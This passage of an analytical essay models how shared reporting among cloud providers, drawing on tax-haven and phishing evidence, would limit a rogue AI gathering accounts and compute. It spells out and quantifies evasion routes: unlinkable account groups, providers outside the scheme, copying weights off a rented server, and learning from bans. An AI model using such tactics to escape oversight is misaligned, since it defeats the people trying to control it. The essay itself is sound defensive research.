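where D is the amount that residents of country *i* hold in haven *j* in quarter *q*, and S is 1 if the two have a treaty by then and 0 if not. The γ terms allow for lasting differences between pairs of countries, the θ terms for events that affect all of them, such as a financial crisis, and ε for everything else. The estimate of β is −0.116, so a treaty reduced deposits by about 11%. Companies with no taxes to evade own perhaps half of these deposits. If so, tax evaders withdrew about 22% of theirs.

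Most of that money moved to other havens rather than going home. Each additional treaty that a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in havens that had no treaty with it, but not in havens that did. Between 2007 and 2011, deposits fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19 treaties that met the international standard, and rose by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two. Total deposits across all havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion. On tapes that later became public, the wealth manager of one of France's richest people suggested moving her Swiss money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France.

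This is displacement, in which misuse moves to places with weaker enforcement instead of stopping, and a clear case of jurisdiction arbitrage. As a check, Johannesen and Zucman ran the same analysis on deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, and found no effect. Their finding on shifting is less robust than their finding of an 11% fall, because it disappears when they allow for separate yearly changes in every country and every haven. They concluded that one agreement covering everybody would work better than adding treaties one at a time.

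### When most countries joined

In 2014, governments agreed on the Common Reporting Standard, under which banks identify their foreign customers and report those customers' balances and income to the tax authorities every year. The tax authorities then send this information to the customers' home countries without waiting for a request. By 2025, 125 tax administrations were taking part, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026), a review for the EU Tax Observatory, a research group.

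*Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) compared deposits in havens with deposits in other countries from late 2014 to late 2017. After a haven passed its reporting law, its deposits from EU and OECD residents fell by 11.9% relative to the other countries. That is hardly more than the treaties achieved, but the study covers only the first few years of the standard. *Hidden Treasures* (Beer, Coelho and Leduc, 2019), an International Monetary Fund study with data from 1995 to 2018, found that automatic exchange cut foreign deposits in offshore centres by 25% on average, a much larger effect than that of exchange on request.

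Deposits are an imperfect measure of success, though, because people may start paying tax on their money without moving it. This seems to have happened on a large scale. Households still held about $12 trillion offshore in 2022, roughly the same share of the world economy as before, but *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* (Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the untaxed part fell from around 90% to 27%.

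The 27% comes from a simple calculation that relies on Danish data. Researchers looked for Danes who had sent money to or from the same foreign account two years running. The foreign bank should have reported every one of these accounts, but in about 30% of cases no report arrived. Alstadsæter and colleagues assume that the same share of offshore wealth goes unreported worldwide, that people still evade tax on 90% of it, as they used to, and that they pay in full on the rest:

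0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

The figure is 15% if people evade tax on only half of the unreported wealth, and 37% if they evade tax on all of it and on a tenth of the reported wealth. Even the highest figure would be a big improvement, but Denmark may not be typical. Parrinello warns that other countries may get poorer information and be less able to use it. He also cites research finding that the amount of money people brought home rose by up to 73% where havens enforced the standard strongly, but that people did not respond where enforcement was weak.

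Hidden ownership remains a problem. Among the tax administrations that provided figures, between 82% and 96% of the accounts that people held directly could be matched to a taxpayer. In Denmark and Britain, only 60% of the companies that do nothing but hold wealth could be matched to their true owners. Banks can also pass their reporting duty to smaller firms, some of which the customer controls. At one bank in the Isle of Man, this left 81% of the wealth of customers from participating countries outside the bank's own reporting. An AI would almost always act through a company or another person, so the 60% figure is probably the better guide to how often its accounts could be traced. Even that may be too high, since the owner on record could be a hired director.

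Some people moved their wealth into assets the standard did not cover. Parrinello reports that about 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, or around $45 billion, went into British property. By January 2026, 76 countries had committed to exchanging information on cryptocurrency and only 26 on property, with the first exchanges due in 2028. A scheme for cloud companies could have the same weakness if it left out resellers or the companies that sell access to models.

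### The country that stayed out

The United States, the world's largest financial centre, does not take part in the standard. Casi and colleagues found that after the standard took effect, foreign deposits in the United States rose by 10.9% compared with deposits in other countries that are not tax havens. They estimated the increase at about $60 billion, while deposits in the havens fell by $46 billion. In the published version, the figures are slightly smaller, at $55 billion and $45 billion. The timing is consistent with money moving from the havens to the United States, but this can't be confirmed because the data do not track individual deposits.

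The United States has its own law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, which makes banks abroad report their American customers or face penalties. The United States mostly receives information under this law, which is less strict than the international standard about identifying the owners behind a company. According to Noked's *Should the United States Adopt CRS?*, the US Government Accountability Office considered whether the country should join the standard and did not recommend joining.

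But the American law also led to the international standard, because other governments saw what the United States could get from foreign banks and wanted the same. A similar push could work for computing, where five American companies own most of the world's AI chips. If the United States required reports from those companies and from anyone who buys their capacity, a reporting scheme could start with high coverage. The scheme would be much weaker if American companies collected warnings from abroad but sent few back, since an AI could then look for a supplier in America.

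### How often misuse moves elsewhere

Criminologists have mostly found displacement to be less certain than the tax studies might suggest. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* points out that offenders can change the time, target, method or type of crime as well as the place. But crime can also fall in places that a measure did not target, often because offenders aren't sure how far it extends. This is called "diffusion of benefits". The hidden tracking devices in American cars, for example, also reduced thefts of cars without them.

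Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crimes harder or riskier to commit, such as better locks or lighting. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises the results. Across more than 570 checks for side effects, 26% showed signs of displacement, where crime moves elsewhere or changes form, and 27% showed signs of diffusion, where crime also falls beyond the measure's target. Among checks for movement between places, diffusion was more common than displacement, at 37% against 23%. In 13 studies with enough data to compare the amounts, less crime was generally displaced than prevented. In Sweden, new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud, with no evidence that the fraudsters turned to other crimes.

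These percentages are shares of cases, not crimes, and many of the studies had weak designs, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* acknowledges. Researchers may also miss displacement to places where they have no data. That would be a particular problem if an AI moved from a large cloud company to a small one abroad.

The reasons crime often doesn't move elsewhere also apply poorly to an AI. Many offenders are opportunists who give up when a crime becomes inconvenient. They prefer places they know, so they are less likely to move to distant ones. Career criminals and people who are after money are more likely to move. An AI that needed computing to keep running would have at least as much reason to persist as a career criminal, and distance would hardly matter to it. The depositors are therefore probably a better comparison than the shoplifters, although most depositors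 left their money where it was when the treaties arrived, and an AI might be more likely to move.

The phishing estimate looks more favourable to partial sharing than the tax studies do, because two companies could have removed more than half of the exposure by sharing only with each other. But a phisher choosing a bank to imitate has no particular reason to care which takedown company the bank employs, whereas a depositor chooses a haven because of what it will or won't report. An AI practising provider arbitrage would choose as the depositor does, so a scheme with low coverage could drive it to suppliers outside the scheme. The phishing estimate also doesn't allow for phishers starting to choose banks by takedown company, which they might have done if sharing had made some banks much harder to attack.

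### Hours, years and an AI

Warnings about phishing have to travel much faster than reports on tax evasion. Phishing does its damage within hours or days, so a list that arrived a week late would be almost useless. A tax evader usually wants to keep a fortune for years, so a yearly report is soon enough to catch most of it. The first countries to adopt the standard exchanged data in September 2017, 20 months after their banks began collecting it.

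How long an AI would need to go undetected is unknown and depends on its goal. If missing information gave Bollinger and colleagues' very active agent five more days, as it gave the phishing sites, the agent could write another 25 million tokens. A delay of 20 months would let it write about three billion. An agent with a 30-day job would finish long before a yearly report arrived. One that wanted to run indefinitely might still lose its accounts because of such a report, unless it had already replaced them.

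Tax authorities also benefit from deterrence, which would hardly work on an AI. A person who hides money can expect a bill and perhaps a prosecution even if she is caught years later, so a small risk of discovery can be enough to make her declare it. An AI might not care about a penalty that arrives after it has finished. Defenders would have to find its accounts while it was still using them, so the speed of phishing takedowns is the safer standard to aim for.

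However, a phishing list is easier to act on quickly than a list of customers, because anyone can open a suspected phishing site and see whether it imitates a bank. This is why Moore and Clayton could propose sharing unchecked entries. A cloud company would find it harder to check whether another company's former customer was an AI.

Cloud companies also have less incentive to act on a warning than takedown companies or tax authorities do. A takedown company is paid by a client to remove the phishing site, and a tax authority can collect money when it learns of an account. A cloud company that learns it is renting machines to an AI is in much the same position as a foreign bank that has to report an account, which gains nothing by reporting and may lose a customer. About 30% of the reports that Denmark should have received never came.

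## How much shared reporting would shrink early accumulation

The phishing and tax figures can't be turned into a forecast for an AI, but a simple model can show which features of a sharing scheme would matter most. The model here is illustrative, and its inputs are round numbers not based on data.

An actor opens *a* accounts a month with cloud companies, AI providers or banks. To keep things simple, every account is worth the same. Each account's own provider detects and closes it at a rate of λ a month. If the providers tell one another nothing, an actor with *k* accounts gains *a* and loses λk each month, so its holdings grow until the two are equal:

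k = a/λ

With *a* = 10 and λ = 0.1, an account lasts ten months on average and the actor ends up with 100 of them.

Now suppose that the providers share reports, so that each detection also closes a fraction *r* of the actor's other accounts. This fraction combines coverage and linkability. If 70% of the other accounts are with members of the scheme, and the members can link 70% of those to the detected one, *r* is about 0.5. Detections come at a rate of λk a month and each costs the actor 1 + r(k − 1) accounts, so holdings level off where

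kλ(1 + r(k − 1)) = a

| Fraction of other accounts closed (*r*) | Average holdings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 62 |
| 0.1 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 14 |
| 1 | 10 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few links. Going from no sharing to *r* = 0.1 removes 73 accounts, and perfect sharing removes only another 17.

The reason is that a bigger network suffers in two ways. It has more accounts that a provider might detect, and it loses more each time one is detected. Losses therefore grow roughly with the square of *k*, and unless *r* is very small, holdings are close to

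k ≈ √(a/(λr))

With sharing, an actor that opens accounts twice as fast ends up with only about 41% more accounts, rather than the twice as many it would have without sharing. To hold 100 accounts at *r* = 1, it would have to open 1,000 a month instead of ten.

Sharing helps less against an actor that was already losing accounts quickly. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) found in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* that people who returned to Wikipedia after a ban had first accounts that were active for a median of 18 days. If an AI's accounts lasted that long, λ would be nearly 1.2. The AI would then hold about nine accounts without any sharing and about four at *r* = 0.5.

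### Building up and losing everything

The equation treats holdings as steady, but in practice they would rise slowly and fall suddenly, much as the rate at which software sends data over the internet does. The software raises its sending rate steadily and cuts it by some fraction whenever the network signals congestion, which happens more often at higher rates. *On the long time behavior of the TCP window size process* (Chafaï, Malrieu and Paroux, 2008) gives the general equation for that process. Applying it to the accounts shows that the square-root formula gives the square root of the average of *k*², which is higher than the plain average whenever *k* varies. At *r* = 1, the actor holds about eight accounts on average over time, not the ten the formula gives.

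It is also useful to know how far an actor can get before anyone detects anything. If it opens accounts steadily, it has *at* of them after *t* months, and its total detection rate by then is λat. The chance of no detection up to that point is exp(−λat²/2). Writing *N* for the number of accounts reached, this becomes

exp(−λN²/2a)

The actor has a 61% chance of reaching 10 accounts undetected, but only about a 1% chance of reaching 30.

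These chances are the same with or without sharing, because sharing only changes what the actor loses when an account is detected. Without sharing, it loses that one account, carries on, and reaches 30 accounts in about 3.6 months. With perfect sharing, it has to start again from nothing after each detection. It would need about 90 attempts on average to reach 30 accounts, which would take around nine years at a little over a month per attempt.

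### Providers outside the scheme

So far we have assumed that every account is equally exposed to shared alerts. Now suppose some providers stay outside the scheme, neither sending alerts nor acting on them, and have room for 20 of the actor's accounts. If these providers detect accounts at the same rate as the others, the actor can keep those 20 places full by opening two accounts a month there, which leaves eight openings a month for providers inside the scheme.

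At *r* = 1 the actor then holds about nine accounts inside and 20 outside, or 29 in total. The total cannot fall below 20, however good the scheme becomes. At *r* = 0.5 the total is 32, so doubling *r* removes only three accounts, while halving the outside capacity would remove nine.

The outsiders' capacity matters much more here than how careless they are. If they detected accounts at only 2% a month, like the laxest of the five suppliers in the earlier example, the total at *r* = 0.5 would rise from 32 to 33. But if they had unlimited capacity, the scheme would achieve nothing, because the actor could move all its business to them, as some depositors did when their haven signed a treaty.

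A reporting scheme should therefore recruit members by how much they can supply. Hofmeyr, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware*, simulated an internet of 10,000 networks, some of which filtered out a fifth of the malicious traffic they handled. Filtering by the 20 largest networks worked better than filtering by 3,000 chosen at random. It cut malicious traffic by 30% if all 20 took part, 27% if 80% of them did and 21% if 60% did. Gaps in membership would probably weaken a reporting scheme more than they weakened filtering in the simulation, because an AI could seek out providers outside the scheme, while the simulated traffic wasn't routed to avoid the filters.

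Adding more members to a shared reporting scheme may not add much new information. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) studied a volunteer group of more than 4,000 members that shared information about online threats during the pandemic. They found that the group mostly collected information the security industry already had.

Capacity outside the reporting scheme may also grow. When Hofmeyr and colleagues let their simulated internet expand while the largest networks blocked traffic from badly infected ones, the networks that lost traffic earned less and grew more slowly than others. Malicious traffic rose by about 9% as a result. If cloud providers in a reporting scheme turned away many suspicious customers, those customers' spending could likewise help providers outside it expand.

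### Accounts that nothing links

An account that no one can link to the others is as safe from shared alerts as one with an outside provider. The average value of *r* can hide this. If each alert has an independent 50% chance of catching each other account, the actor holds 14 accounts. If instead half of the accounts it opens can always be linked to one another and the other half never can, it builds up 50 unlinkable accounts and about seven linkable ones, or 57 in total.

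Gallo and Roldán-Correa (2026), in *Immigration Processes with Binomial Catastrophes and Random Survival Parameters*, study populations that gain members steadily and suffer repeated disasters. They prove that if every member has the same chance of surviving a disaster, and that chance is below 100%, the population eventually dies out no matter how fast new members arrive. If members have different, permanent chances of survival, the population may last forever, because the members most likely to survive accumulate. With survival chances spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ten arrivals for every disaster, it has a 90% probability of lasting forever. The result doesn't carry over exactly to an AI's accounts, since disasters in this model don't become more frequent as the population grows, but it suggests that whether an AI keeps a foothold could depend on its few best-hidden accounts.

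Evidence on how well companies can link accounts is mixed. Niverthi and colleagues cite Reddit's own figure that moderators identify only about 10% of people who return after a ban. But a program that compared behaviour, such as writing style and timing, scored 0.97 at matching returning Wikipedia users to their old accounts, where 1 means that the right account always comes first. All 8,551 pairs in the data were people whom Wikipedia had already caught, so the test left out the best-disguised ones.

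Linking accounts through shared technical clues looks harder. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites a comparison of two leading security companies whose data on the same attackers overlapped by only 2.5% to 4%. Each company evidently sees things the other misses, which is a good reason to combine their data. But the low overlap also means that two providers with accounts from the same actor may find almost no clues in common.

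An AI could respond by keeping its accounts in separate groups. If an alert closes everything in one group and nothing in the others, four groups hold about twice as much in total as one group would. But each group needs its own money and identity. If a completely separate account takes four times as long to set up, the AI can open only 2.5 a month and will hold 25. That is more than the 14 it would have at *r* = 0.5, but a quarter of what it would have held without the scheme, even though no shared alert ever closes one of its accounts.

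So the most important factor in this case is how expensive it is to make an account that nothing links to the others. Identity checks could help a lot even if an AI can pass them, provided that passing them again under a different identity takes significant time and money.

### Slow alerts

Suppose that *r* is 1 but an alert takes *D* months to have any effect, and that it then closes only the accounts that were open when the detection happened. Holdings settle where

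λk² = a(1 + (k − 1)(1 − e^(−λD)))

| Delay before a shared alert takes effect | Average holdings |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| One week | 11 |
| One month | 15 |
| Three months | 29 |
| One year | 70 |
| Alert never arrives | 100 |

Delaying shared reports by a week would hardly matter, because an account lasts about a month even with perfect sharing. Reporting only once a year would lose most of the benefit.

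Whether a delay is long depends on how fast the actor works. If it opened ten accounts a day and providers had a 10% chance of finding each one per day, the table's figures would apply with days in place of months. A one-week delay would then leave it with about 50 accounts.

Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, measured how quickly security companies pass on warnings. They sent 30 companies harmless but suspicious-looking programs, each with a hidden marker to track it from one company to the next. Companies often shared hours or days late, which made the time before somebody blocked the threat up to 20% longer.

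Failing to share detections was a bigger problem than sharing them slowly. About 67% of the companies analysed the programs, but only 17% shared what they found. In the model, if only 17% of detections led to an alert, and each alert closed all the actor's accounts immediately, the actor would hold about 22 accounts, compared with 11 if every detection led to an alert that took a week.

Some warnings take much longer. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined six serious software flaws and the internet addresses and domains that 16 sources linked to attacks on them. The first entries appeared between two and 30 days after the flaw became public. In the slowest case, the first batch held 44% of the addresses that the sources would eventually list, and five days later the lists held 98%. Reports about a cloud scheme might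 follow the same pattern, with few at first and then a sudden rush once somebody works out what to look for.

How quickly information is shared also depends on its type. *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence* found that organisations shared about 72% of malicious web addresses by the day they appeared on VirusTotal, a large public service for checking suspicious files and links. Descriptions of malicious software arrived much later. An account identifier is more like a web address, so a provider could probably share it quickly if it didn't have to investigate the customer first.

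### False matches

The equation leaves out wrong matches, in which honest customers lose their accounts, because they don't affect the actor. But too many of them would make providers ignore alerts or leave the scheme. Providers can avoid this by requiring stronger evidence before they act, which lowers *r*.

Because of the square-root pattern, requiring two matching identifiers instead of one is a good trade. Suppose that a provider acts on any single matching identifier and *r* is 0.5. If it waits for two, and each has an independent 50% chance of matching, *r* falls to 0.25 and the actor's holdings rise from 14 to 19. In the earlier denylist example, the same change reduced wrong matches from about 1,000 to one, and it would be worthwhile for defenders even if the reduction were much smaller.

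Hofmeyr and colleagues found something similar when they simulated networks that blocked all traffic from badly infected networks. Blocking enough to lose 15% of legitimate traffic instead of 10% reduced malicious traffic by only another 23%, and beyond a certain point stricter blocking didn't help any further.

Shared entries can also be wrong. *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence* found wrong information in 19% of the records about attackers. If a fifth of alerts were useless, *r* would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 and the actor would gain about one account. But an entry that points to the wrong person harms that person far more than it helps the AI. The choice of threshold therefore depends much more on how many honest customers each rule would catch than on how many of the AI's accounts it would miss.

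### Resources that outlast a ban

Suppose that each account earns $100 a month and the actor immediately moves the money somewhere that providers can't reach.

Without sharing, the actor's holdings grow slowly towards 100 accounts, and in the first year it gets about 500 account-months of use, worth $50,000. With perfect sharing, it averages eight accounts and gets fewer than 100 account-months, worth less than $10,000, which is a reduction of about 80%. The money still accumulates, though, and reaches $50,000 after a little over five years.

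For resources like these, sharing delays accumulation, and the time the actor has before a general alarm matters most. Sharing might also make that alarm come sooner. Without sharing, providers in the model make ten separate detections a month, each of which looks like one bad customer. With perfect sharing, they make fewer than one a month, but each typically exposes about a dozen connected accounts. Someone who sees those accounts together is much more likely to realise that something unusual is happening.

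An AI would need to move some resources out of an account only once. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that if a few people had received a dangerous model's weights, authorities might be able to stop the spread, but could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy. If an AI used a rented server to copy its weights elsewhere, closing the server's account the next day would be too late to prevent the copy. The total number of accounts the AI held would then matter much less than whether anyone caught that one in time.

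### What the holdings are worth

How much an AI's accounts help it depends on how much access remains once providers have been widely alerted, and on what the AI can do with that access. The number of accounts is therefore a poor measure of their value.

Suppose an AI has 100 ordinary cloud accounts and 5% survive the alarm, which leaves it with five. If it instead had 14 well-hidden accounts and 80% survived, it would have about 11. A sharing scheme that pushed the AI from the first situation to the second would reduce early accumulation by 86% but leave the AI with more accounts after the alarm.

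A working reporting scheme should normally also reduce the number of accounts that survive an alarm, because defenders can use the same links between accounts when they respond. If they close half of an actor's accounts, an actor with 100 keeps 50 and one with 14 keeps seven. The worrying case is one where the scheme removes the accounts that are easy to link and leaves only those that defenders cannot link.

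Computing power is the resource defenders have the best chance of taking back. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats AI chips as the main point of intervention because authorities can limit access to them, monitor what they run or shut them off. METR (2026) judged that the agents it examined could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Those agents ran on their developers' own machines, and an AI with copies at many outside suppliers would be harder to stop.

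What the AI can do often depends on whether it has enough resources for a particular purpose. If each account came with eight chips, four accounts would provide the 32 needed to run a strong open-weight model. Even with perfect sharing, the modeled actor would have at least four accounts about 70% of the time, although it would lose everything once every five or six weeks. It would have 30 or more accounts less than 1% of the time.

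A weaker model needs even less computing power. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), some smaller open-weight models run on a single A100 chip, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour. One account would be enough to rent it, and the actor would have more than a 90% chance of keeping at least one. Shared reporting is good at keeping an AI's operation small but rarely eliminates it, so its value depends mostly on how much damage an AI can do at that scale.

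### When holdings pay for more holdings

In the model so far, the actor opens accounts at a constant rate. An AI might open them faster as it grows, since it can use its accounts to earn money for more. Bollinger and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which extra computing power makes an agent more capable, which would not happen to a human criminal.

Suppose that each account lets the actor open another 0.2 accounts a month, on top of the original ten. Without sharing, every account now brings in more than the 0.1 a month that it loses to detection. Holdings pass 1,000 after two years and keep growing for as long as there is anything left to buy. With sharing, they settle where

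kλ(1 + r(k − 1)) = a + 0.2k

which is about 16 accounts at *r* = 0.5 and 38 at *r* = 0.1. Gains grow in proportion to holdings but losses grow with their square, so losses eventually catch up.

The best argument for shared reporting is probably that it can cap the holdings of an actor that uses what it gains to acquire more, when those holdings would otherwise grow without limit. If the actor acquires at a steady rate, reporting makes its holdings several times smaller. Even a rather poor scheme would have these effects, as long as most suppliers belonged to it. Providers outside the scheme would undermine them if they had enough capacity, because the actor could keep growing there. Accounts that nobody can link would also undermine them, and Bollinger and colleagues expect a more capable agent to get better at leaving few traces.

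### Whether sharing teaches the AI what gets noticed

When several accounts close at once, an AI that controls them learns that something connected them. It can compare them with the accounts that stayed open to try to work out what the link was. A shared reporting scheme might therefore help the AI learn to hide better.

Criminals learn from defenders. Galloway and colleagues found more than 800 programs uploaded to VirusTotal over 90 days in early 2025 that contained details of particular security companies' testing systems, apparently to avoid detection there. When they simulated this sort of evasion, the number of companies that received the extracted information fell by 25%. Shared information can also leak. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017), a study of groups that share information about attacks, warns that an adversary who sees a report can use it against organisations that are slower to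 update their systems.

AI systems that copy themselves could get better at avoiding detection without understanding why some copies were caught. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an evolutionary pressure in which the copies that best avoid detection replace the others. Shared alerts would strengthen that pressure by more quickly removing the copies that can be linked to one another.

In the model, this kind of learning would have to be extremely effective for sharing to increase the number of accounts. If the actor learned from the scheme only how to break links, the worst result would be *r* = 0 and 100 accounts, the same as with no scheme. If the links survived and *r* stayed at 0.5, the actor could get back to 100 accounts only by making each one about 50 times harder to detect. Losing a quarter of the recipients, as in the simulation by Galloway and colleagues, would reduce *r*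 from 0.5 to 0.375 and raise the number of accounts from 14 to about 16.

The actor would do better if it learned both to keep its accounts unlinked and to halve its detection rate. It would then hold 200 accounts, and defenders would be worse off than if they had never shared reports. But the actor can also learn about detection when providers don't share. In that case it has ten bans a month to study and keeps almost all its other accounts. With perfect sharing, it has less than one chance a month to learn from a ban, and it loses all its accounts each time.

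The objection is more convincing for the period after a general alarm. By then, years of selection may have left the AI with a few accounts that are very hard to find, like the 14 well-hidden ones above. Defenders can reduce this risk by telling banned customers as little as possible about why they were banned, and by limiting who can read the shared evidence. They could also close linked accounts at random times over a week instead of all at once, which would make it harder to see what had connected them. Based on the model's figures for delay, this would let the AI keep about one extra account.
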